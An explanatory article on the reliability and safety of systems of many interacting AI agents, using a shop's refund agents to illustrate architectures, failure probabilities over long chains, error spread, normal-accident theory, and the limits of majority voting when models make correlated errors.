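# Safety and reliability of systems composed of many interacting AI agents

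## What is a system of many AI agents, and what would make it reliable?

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Companies use these systems to write software, answer customers and prepare financial documents, often because several agents working in parallel finish a long job sooner than one. Researchers who work on the safety and reliability of these systems study how often the group as a whole goes wrong, how much harm results, who has to fix the problem, and how much people come to depend on the system. Engineers developed much of the vocabulary earlier, for aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars.

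### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

In this field, an agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) plus software that lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to proceed with a task, acts using its tools, observes what happened, and starts again. The report does not count a program without this loop as an agent, however good its answers. The surrounding software carries out the actions and feeds the results back to the model. It can also make the agent wait for a person's approval, so the same model can be closely supervised in one company and run freely in another.

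Two agents form a system when one can affect what the other does or knows. This can happen through a message, a direct call between programs, or a file that both read and write. Two running copies of one agent count as two agents because each has its own context, the text it is working from. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines or checks their work. A *handoff* occurs when one agent passes a task or a result to another.

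OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" in a narrower sense, to mean moving control of the conversation to a specialist agent, which then writes to the customer itself. The alternative is a manager agent that calls on specialists but writes the reply. OpenAI advises developers to start with a single agent where they can and to add specialists only for a clear gain, because splitting too early adds prompts, records to read and points that need someone's approval.

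### Four architectures and one refund

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a £40 kettle arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop uses three agents to handle the request. The reader works out which order the customer means, the policy checker compares the case with the shop's refund rules, and the payer sends the money. The system's *architecture* is which agents can communicate with which. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of architecture.

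In an *independent* architecture, the agents don't communicate with each other, and each sends its output to a common collecting step. All three would get the customer's message at once. The reader would return an order number, the checker would return "broken goods qualify", and the payer would prepare a payment for whatever sum the message mentions. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the collecting step joins the outputs without comparing them. If the customer typed £400 by mistake, it would combine the £40 order and the £400 payment without flagging the difference.

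In a *centralised* architecture, the three specialists communicate only through an orchestrator. The orchestrator sends the message to the reader, gets the order back, and sends it to the checker. It instructs the payer to send £40 only after the checker approves. This gives the shop one obvious place to catch the mismatch, but a mistake or delay there holds up everything.

A *decentralised* architecture has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they discuss in rounds until they agree. For example, the checker objects that the order is fourteen months old, and the payer waits while the reader looks again and finds a newer one. A *hybrid* architecture keeps the orchestrator and adds a few direct links between agents. The checker can ask the reader for the delivery date directly, but the orchestrator still gives the instruction to pay.

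Many customer-service systems are simpler than any of these. In a chain, the reader passes the case to the checker, and the checker passes it to the payer. This is roughly a decentralised system with most of the links removed. Reid and colleagues found systems built in such stages already in use, often with only one agent active at a time. The choice of architecture matters a good deal. Compared with a single agent, the groups that Kim and colleagues built ranged from 81% better on a financial task to 70% worse on a planning task.

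An *error* is a wrong output by one agent, such as the reader picking the wrong order. It becomes a *failure*, a wrong result of the whole system, only if the checker and the payer let it through and the shop pays the wrong amount.

### Where such systems are in use

Coding is well ahead of other uses of multi-agent systems. Helper agents, usually called subagents, became generally available in OpenAI's coding tool Codex on 16 March 2026, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted that day that coding tools now widely supported them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, one command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with its own copy of the files. These subagents report only to the agent that started them, so the arrangement is centralised. Anthropic also offers "agent teams", which are closer to a hybrid. A lead agent assigns the work, but teammates share a task list and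 message each other directly. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic says that teams suit work that teammates can do independently, and warns that they use significantly more tokens (the units of text by which providers charge).

Developers used to fix subagents' roles by hand. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this practice would fade and that models would decide how many subagents to start. Products have moved some way in that direction. OpenAI now provides tools that let a main agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents.

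Outside coding, the evidence is patchier. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. In November, Lorica (2026) collected examples of more extensive coordination in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and Duke Energy's agents coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electrical grid. In both cases, people remain responsible for the final analysis or decision. Lorica cautions that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Neither source measures how common such systems are, and both could be right if a few large firms are ahead of the rest.

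Agents from different firms have also begun to deal with one another, so it matters who can set the rules. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum level of governance that applies to all the agents.

*Singular governance* means that one organisation runs every agent. The shop owns its reader, checker and payer, and can change or stop any of them. *Federated governance* means that several organisations accept shared rules. For example, the shop might sell through a marketplace where a customer's own agent signs in, accepts the terms and files the refund request. The shop cannot inspect that agent, but the marketplace can impose a standard request form and a way of settling disputes. In real cases, people often still act for one side. For example, agents from the software company Pactum negotiate within set limits with people representing Walmart's suppliers.

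*Open environments* have no common authority. For example, if an unknown agent fills in the shop's public refund form, the shop cannot tell who runs it, or even that it is an agent. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any such agent may be hostile. A firm can limit what its own agents can do, or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are mostly immature. Payment systems are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

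A firm can end up in this last setting without choosing it. Reid and colleagues report that a growing share of requests to customer-service agents, including refund disputes, comes from agents or AI browsers acting for consumers. A shop that designed three agents for human customers may therefore be running part of a four-agent system that includes an agent it has never tested.

### Four questions that people run together

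*Reliability* is how often the system does its job. *Safety* is how bad the consequences are when it does not. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or organisation to explain what the system did, correct it and remedy any harm. *Trust* is a person's expectation that the system will do its job. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In a hypothetical example, two shops use AI agents to handle refunds. Shop A's agents wrongly turn down 4 valid refunds in every 100, but when the customer complains, a clerk reviews the request and the money goes out a day late. Shop B's agents make only one error in every 100 requests, but each error sends the money and the customer's name and address to a stranger. Shop B's agents are more reliable because they make fewer errors, but they are clearly less safe because their errors do more harm.

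A common formula for risk gives shops A and B the same score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores safety by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. Shop A has a 4% chance of a minor breach, with severity 0.25, so it scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Shop B has a 1% chance of a grave breach, with severity 1, so it scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The paper therefore also reports the two factors separately. It counts safety as one side of reliability in a broad sense, but leaves it out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

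Shop B could still be more accountable than Shop A. It might log every handoff and have a named manager who traces each stray payment and compensates the customer, while Shop A keeps no records and blames the software. (Which of the firms involved is legally responsible is a harder question.) Customers' trust may not reflect any of these differences. Shop A's customers get instant, polite answers and may never learn that a refusal was wrong, so they go on expecting good service. One news story about a leaked address could drive away Shop B's customers, even though its agents fail a quarter as often as Shop A's.

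### Measuring reliability

The basic measure of reliability, taken from safety engineering, is the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one complete request, from the customer's message to the payment. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to multi-agent systems. If the probability is θ and requests fail independently, the chance of handling N requests without a failure is (1 − θ)^N. A system that handles 99% of requests correctly has a 90% chance of handling ten without a failure and a 37% chance of handling a hundred.

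The value of θ depends on what customers ask for. Suppose the shop's agents fail on 1% of simple requests and 20% of complicated ones, such as those involving part-returned orders and discount codes. On a test set with 10% complicated requests, the system fails 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of the time. After Christmas, complicated requests make up 40% of the traffic, and the same system fails 8.6% of the time. Its chance of handling ten refunds in a row without a failure drops from about 75% to 41%. Engineers call the mix of requests a system receives in use its *operational profile*. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) has its own mix, which may be very different.

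In a small study, Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages on nine chemicals and list the hazard statements, about ten times per chemical. On the two chemicals with a single hazard statement, none of the models failed in 58 runs. On the seven with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that firms can run on their own machines, in 30 of 70. A test using only the single-statement pages would have shown no difference between the models.

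The mix of requests is uncertain when the shop has few records. The method that Tunctürk and colleagues propose therefore gives a range instead of one number. If m of M logged requests are tangled, the share of tangled requests lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number expressing how little anyone knew beforehand. With s = 2 and 4 tangled requests out of 10, the share is between 33% and 50%, and the shop's failure rate is between 7.3% and 10.5%. A log of a thousand requests would shrink the range to almost nothing. In their case study, they had no usage log and assumed a mix.

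Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system gives the same result each time it attempts a task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose a shop tests two refund systems on equal numbers of ten kinds of request. The first always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, while the second succeeds 80% of the time on every kind. Both have 80% accuracy, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. The shop can fix the first system by sending the two failing kinds of request to a clerk, but it doesn't know which requests the second will get wrong. A system that fails every time also scores 1, so a high consistency score doesn't by itself make a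 system good.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially across those releases. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only a little, with a moderate gain on simulated customer service and almost none on general research tasks. Most models still performed well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, as judged by another language model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures will become outdated.

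Some of the apparent failures that lowered the accuracy figures were caused by errors in the benchmark itself. An earlier team had found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the board.

All of these tests measured single agents, so good scores for the reader, the checker and the payer do not show how reliable the whole shop is. The step that combines their work can also fail. Suppose the shop runs three policy checkers and pays when two of them approve. Tunctürk and colleagues write the system's failure probability as θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ, where Φ is the chance that at least two checkers are wrong and θ_V is the chance that the vote-counting step itself goes wrong, for instance by reading "approve in part" as "approve". If Φ is 1% and θ_V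 is 2%, the system fails on about 3% of requests. Better checkers can bring that down towards 2%, but even adding more checkers cannot bring it below 2%.

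## Why could failures grow faster than the number of agents?

If failures grew in proportion to the number of agents, a system ten times the size of the shop's would fail ten times as often. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned of a worse outcome, in which errors that are acceptable in one agent could compound across a network. They expect AI networks to be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, partly because software is easy to copy. Four arguments support the worry, based on long chains of steps, links between agents, the spread of errors, and accidents that nobody could foresee.

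### Chains of steps

The formula for handling many requests in a row without a failure also applies to the steps within a single job. If all n steps must succeed and each fails independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37%. At that rate, failure becomes more likely than success at 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

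In a chain of this kind, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. People often describe this as failure growing exponentially, but the failure rate can't grow faster than the number of steps. It rises from 18% at 20 steps to 63% at 100, so five times as many steps produce about three and a half times as many failures.

One agent that takes 20 steps is as likely to succeed as 20 agents that take one step each, if every step is equally reliable and nothing goes wrong between agents. Extra agents do harm in such a chain mainly by adding handoffs. If each step fails 1% of the time, one agent completes all 20 steps 82% of the time. Ten agents sharing those steps need nine handoffs, and if each handoff also fails 1% of the time, success drops to 75%. Ten specialized agents would succeed more often than the single agent if they cut the failure rate of every step and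 handoff below about 0.7%.

The weak point is the assumption that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate roughly fitted the results of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If the rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. The best model in those tests, now long superseded, completed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Given the first result, a constant rate would put 80% success at 19 minutes, which is close to the measured 15.

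Ord has since given up the constant rate and concluded in 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this either, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have no risk and the other half have a 5% risk of failure at each step. Average success is 68% at 20 steps and 56% at 40. If every task had the same constant risk, success at 40 steps would be only 46% (68% squared). The risk therefore appears to decline even though it is constant within each task.

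Zhao also ran four experiments in which two openly available models performed the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task every time. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to read. If the same holds for real work, dividing a job among agents with short instructions could make each step more reliable, even though it adds handoffs.

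Larger tests also give the formula mixed support. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long. The actual rate was 22.2%, which fits the paper's explanation that an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. But the average success rate for all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34%, and it rose slightly on the longest tasks.

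Repairing errors can make jobs much less likely to fail. Wang and colleagues consider a hypothetical agent with a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step. Once it has an error, the job has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. About 10% of jobs survive 100 steps if the agent can't repair errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step.

Checks before each handoff work similarly. If they catch and repair 90% of errors, a 1% failure rate per step becomes 0.1%, and 100 steps all succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%. This holds only if the checker doesn't miss the same errors the worker tends to make, which is doubtful when both run on the same model.

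### Links between agents

The number of handoffs can grow much faster than the number of agents. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five agents have 10 pairs and 50 agents have 1,225. Suppose that every pair must agree on something during a job, and that one exchange in a thousand goes wrong. Five agents would have a misunderstanding in about 1% of jobs and 50 agents in about 71%, so ten times as many agents would make misunderstandings about seventy times as common.

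In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks used this count of pairs to explain why large software teams finish late. Four workers have six times as many pairs as two. The count applies if each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, a condition that people who cite the formula often leave out. Cotton pickers don't need to coordinate, so twice as many pickers can pick twice as much. Programmers do need to, and newcomers also take up the time of the colleagues who train them. Brooks therefore proposed that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though he introduced this rule, known as Brooks's law, as an outrageous oversimplification.

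Some of Brooks's argument applies poorly to AI agents. A new copy of an agent can read its instructions in seconds, so training takes far less time than it does for people. Brooks was also measuring effort rather than errors, although he thought that correcting the results of miscommunication made up a large part of that effort. The formula n(n − 1)/2 counts every possible link, but in a system of 50 agents, most pairs may have no reason to communicate.

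Designers can also remove links. Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person designs and writes the program and the rest support that person. An orchestrator has a similar role among agents. If one of the 50 agents is the orchestrator and the others communicate only with it, 49 links remain. If one link in a thousand produces a misunderstanding, 4.8% of jobs would have at least one, compared with 71% when every pair must communicate.

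An orchestrator that reads the work of 49 agents may overlook things. A middle layer can help. A system with one orchestrator and seven team leads, each in charge of six workers, also has 50 agents and 49 links, but no agent deals with more than seven others. But a mistake by the orchestrator or a team lead can reach every agent below it.

### Errors that spread

Errors can also multiply, because an agent that accepts a wrong output may build on it and pass on a wrong output of its own. If m agents read each wrong output and each accepts it with probability q, one error produces mq new errors on average. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

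Suppose five agents read each output and each accepts an error 30% of the time. One error then leads to an average of 1.5 others, those lead to 2.25, and the fifth round adds about 7.6, for a total of about 21 including the original. If each reader accepts only 10% of errors, one error leads to 0.5 others and then 0.25, and the total averages two. The threshold is mq = 1, where m is the number of readers and q is the acceptance rate. Near this threshold, a small change in the acceptance rate has a large effect on the total. With five readers, a rate of 19% gives an average total of 20 errors, while at 21% the average keeps growing as long as there are new agents to reach. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that a gradual change in a network's connections can suddenly change how the whole network behaves.

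These figures are averages, so an error can die out by chance even at 1.5. All five readers reject the original error 17% of the time, and about a third of errors eventually die out.

The formula also gives each error only one round to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that keep repeating an error until something corrects them. In this model, an error spreads at first if the acceptance rate multiplied by the network's connectivity exceeds the share of mistaken agents that recover in each round. When every agent reads m others, the connectivity is m. Five readers and a 10% acceptance rate looked safe above, but if only 20% of mistaken agents recover per round, each one repeats its error for five rounds on average. The ratio of spread to recovery is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is above 1, so the error spreads.

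Xie and colleagues fitted this model to tests with planted false claims and found recovery rates between 0% and 2.5% per round. At such rates, an error can grow even if agents accept few of the false claims they read. Agents may treat their own spontaneous mistakes differently from planted ones, so these rates suggest a risk but don't predict how often agents would recover from spontaneous mistakes.

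Staying below the threshold doesn't always prevent failures. In a one-way chain, only one agent reads each output, so mq can never exceed 1 and errors never multiply, but they can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues estimated an acceptance rate of 92% in a layered arrangement. At that rate, the shop's payer would act on about 85% of the reader's mistakes (0.92 × 0.92), because the checker and then the payer would each have to accept them.

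An average can also overstate how far an error will spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim among six agents running on the model grok-4.3. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours accepted the claim. This was a third of the neighbours in every arrangement, so more links meant more errors. Yet with five neighbours, the claim spread no further after the first round, even though the average was well above 1.

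This happened because Niu and colleagues had told each agent how reliable its own evidence and the false report were. The agents always followed the stronger source, and only two of the six had evidence weaker than the report, so it could spread no further than those two. An average acceptance rate of one third can therefore mean that a few agents accept almost any false report while the others accept none.

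Niu and colleagues also show that adding readers needn't raise the number of new errors. If an agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, ten readers who each accept 15% of its errors produce an average of 1.5 new errors per original error, the same as five readers who each accept 30%. Whether real agents work like this depends on the software. Ten agents can each receive a full copy of a message, but a sender with a limited message allowance may have to tell each reader less.

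### Normal accidents

The arguments so far concern failures that someone could in principle trace to a particular step, message or false claim. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which several small faults combine. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

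Perrow thinks such accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. *Complex interaction* means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't anticipate. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another immediately and in a fixed order, with no time to stop or try something else. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, but he expects them to be rare.

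The shop could have a small accident of this kind. Suppose the reader's search tool times out and returns the previous customer's order. Normally the checker would compare the order with the customer's file and see the wrong name, but another agent has locked the file, so the checker relies on the reader's summary. That is harmless when the summary is right. This time it is wrong, and seconds later the payer sends the money to the wrong person. A one-day delay before payment would loosen the coupling and give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

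A rough count suggests why the number of parts might matter, although Perrow offers no formula. Ten parts can form 210 groups of four, and 50 parts can form 230,300. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty on any request, at least four will be faulty together on about one request in 500,000 with ten parts and one in 600 with 50. Engineers couldn't test every combination in the larger system. Most combinations would do no harm, though, and the count matters only where the faulty parts can affect one another.

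Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each safeguard is another part. Perrow warns in *Normal Accidents* that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complicated. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) predicts accidents of this kind from AI agents that companies assign to fix outages. If the agents can't fix a problem, they might keep trying and make it worse, leaving people to deal with both the original fault and the agents' repairs. Hochstein still expects agents to handle many ordinary outages successfully.

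The theory also makes the choice of architecture harder. Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and respond quickly, while systems with complex interactions need local control, because only people close to the work can make sense of small, strange faults. An orchestrator has the wider view but may know only what other agents report.

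### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that had long avoided disaster despite doing dangerous work. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others credited technical expertise, constant learning and a high priority on safety. Karl Weick and colleagues later described five habits: looking out for failure, resisting simple explanations, paying attention to daily operations, preparing to recover, and deferring to people with experience. On this view, an organisation can run a complex, tightly coupled system safely if its people work in these ways.

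*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticized both sides. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents in the industries he classed as complex and tightly coupled. But commercial aviation, which he put in that group, has a very low accident rate, while mining, which he considered simpler, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were by how often they had accidents.

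The success of air traffic control is also consistent with Perrow's argument, because engineers deliberately made the system loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, restricted how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself partly credits separation rules, so the two sides are closer on this example than the dispute suggests. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how the particular system is designed, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding backup parts. For the shop, a cap on automatic refunds might help more than a fourth agent.

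I find this more convincing than the claim that good habits alone are enough, particularly for AI agents.

This is because the habits depend on people noticing small anomalies and acting on them, and agents often don't. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to review 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

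### Numbers or connections?

If a hundred agents each handle a separate refund and share no files or messages, they have a hundred times as many failures as one agent. None of the four arguments gives a reason for failures to grow faster than the number of agents in that case. The chain formula depends on how many steps must succeed, regardless of which agents perform them. The number of pairs depends on the number of agents, but only if every agent has to coordinate with every other. Perrow's accidents happen only when parts can interact and there is too little time to intervene.

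The threshold for spread, mq = 1, doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a system of six agents can be above it while a system of a thousand is below it. But above the threshold, a larger system has both more agents that can make the first error and more that can accept it. Suppose each agent starts an error in one job per thousand. Below the threshold, if each error leads to two wrong outputs in total, going from 10 agents to 100 raises the average from 0.02 wrong outputs per job to 0.2, a tenfold increase. Above the threshold, if each error reaches half of the agents, the average rises from 0.05 to 5, a hundredfold increase.

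Experiments also suggest that the connections between agents matter, as well as the quality of each agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to planted errors and used the results to predict the effect on whole systems with six different workflows. Their predictions had to account for who read whose work and where the error entered, because an agent's tendency to accept errors didn't alone determine the system's outcome.

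## When does adding agents make errors rarer?

In a chain, every extra step makes failure more likely, because all of the steps have to succeed. Engineers can instead give several agents the same job and use the answer that most of them give. This *redundancy* can make failures much rarer, as long as the agents don't all go wrong on the same requests.

### Majority voting

Suppose the shop runs three policy checkers, each of which is wrong on 10% of refund requests, and follows the majority. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that two particular checkers are wrong and the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. There are three such pairs, so exactly two checkers are wrong 2.7% of the time. All three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of requests. Five checkers would lower this to 0.9% and seven to 0.3%.

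The French mathematician Condorcet proved a general version of this result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes *competence*, which means that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes *independence*, which means that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that the others are. Under these conditions, among groups with an odd number of voters, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

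Voting between two options makes errors more common if each voter is wrong more than half the time. Three independent checkers that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time, and 101 of them do so about 98% of the time. When there are more than two options, a correct answer that only 40% of agents give can still win if the other 60% are split among several wrong answers.

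Independence is harder to achieve. Agents that discuss a case may persuade one another of a wrong answer, but keeping them apart doesn't make them independent, because they can still rely on the same misleading evidence or the same faulty reasoning.

### Shared causes

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several agents fail for the same reason. The shop's three checkers might all read an outdated policy page, or run on the same model and misread the same sentence. The cause can also lie earlier in the process. If the reader picks the wrong order, all three checkers will assess that order, and adding a fourth won't help.

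Tunctürk and colleagues use a standard engineering model that splits each agent's failures into those with a shared cause and those that occur separately. Suppose three checkers each fail on 10% of requests, and 30% of each checker's failures have a shared cause. All three fail together on 30% of 10%, or 3%, of requests. On the other 97%, each checker fails separately 7.2% of the time (7/97), which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.072² × 0.928 + 0.072³ = 1.49% of those requests. The overall error rate is therefore 3% + 0.97 × 1.49%, or about 4.4%, compared with 2.8% if all failures were independent.

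Adding checkers reduces only the separate part, so the failure rate can't go below 3%. The vote-counting step can also fail, which raises this minimum. The table shows how often the system fails if each checker is wrong 10% of the time.

| Number of checkers | Independent failures | 30% of failures shared | 30% shared, and vote counting fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
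| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

If vote counting failed on about 6% of requests, three checkers would be no better than one.

This model assumes that a shared cause defeats every agent. A milder kind of dependence can be worse for voting. Suppose one request in eight is tricky, and each checker is wrong on about 80% of the tricky requests and never wrong on the rest, so it fails on 10% of all requests. A majority of three is wrong on about 90% of the tricky requests, so the vote fails on 11.2% of all requests. With many checkers, the vote fails on nearly all the tricky requests, or about 12.5% of the total. Averaged over all requests, the checkers meet Condorcet's condition of being right more than half the time, but they don't meet it on the tricky requests.

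### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million random inputs.

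The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Several of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings of geometry. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

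In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

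Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority of three failed 131 times. This comparison makes voting look somewhat better than it is, because one bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting did prevent most of that program's failures, since it failed 10,469 times on its own and the worst group of three failed only 419 times.

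It is also hard to show in advance that failures are independent. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 requests and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Checking that rate would take hundreds of millions of requests. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues for similar reasons that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must be extremely reliable.

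### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question and covers over 350 language models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the most accurate models may mean choosing ones that make the same mistakes.

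These figures don't directly show how often a vote will fail, because they leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Picking at random is also a low standard for comparison, because even independent voters will tend to choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that some of the agreement on "wrong" answers came from flaws in the test rather than mistakes by the models.

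*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested voting with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority judgment of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two models, k models are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

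All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may reflect unclear questions. But a test with more definite answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

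Using models from several companies helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. It cites one experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

### A vote or the best model?

Tunctürk and colleagues also compared a vote among three models with the best of those models alone. In the chemical-hazard task described earlier, the voting system kept every statement that at least two models had reported. It failed in 1 of 70 runs on the seven chemicals with several statements. On the same chemicals, GPT-5-mini alone never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed about 10% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-3B about 43%.

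The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining run, Gemini returned nothing because of a server error. The other two models then had to agree on each statement, and Qwen left one out. The failure came partly from the rule for combining answers, which worked less well when an agent was missing.

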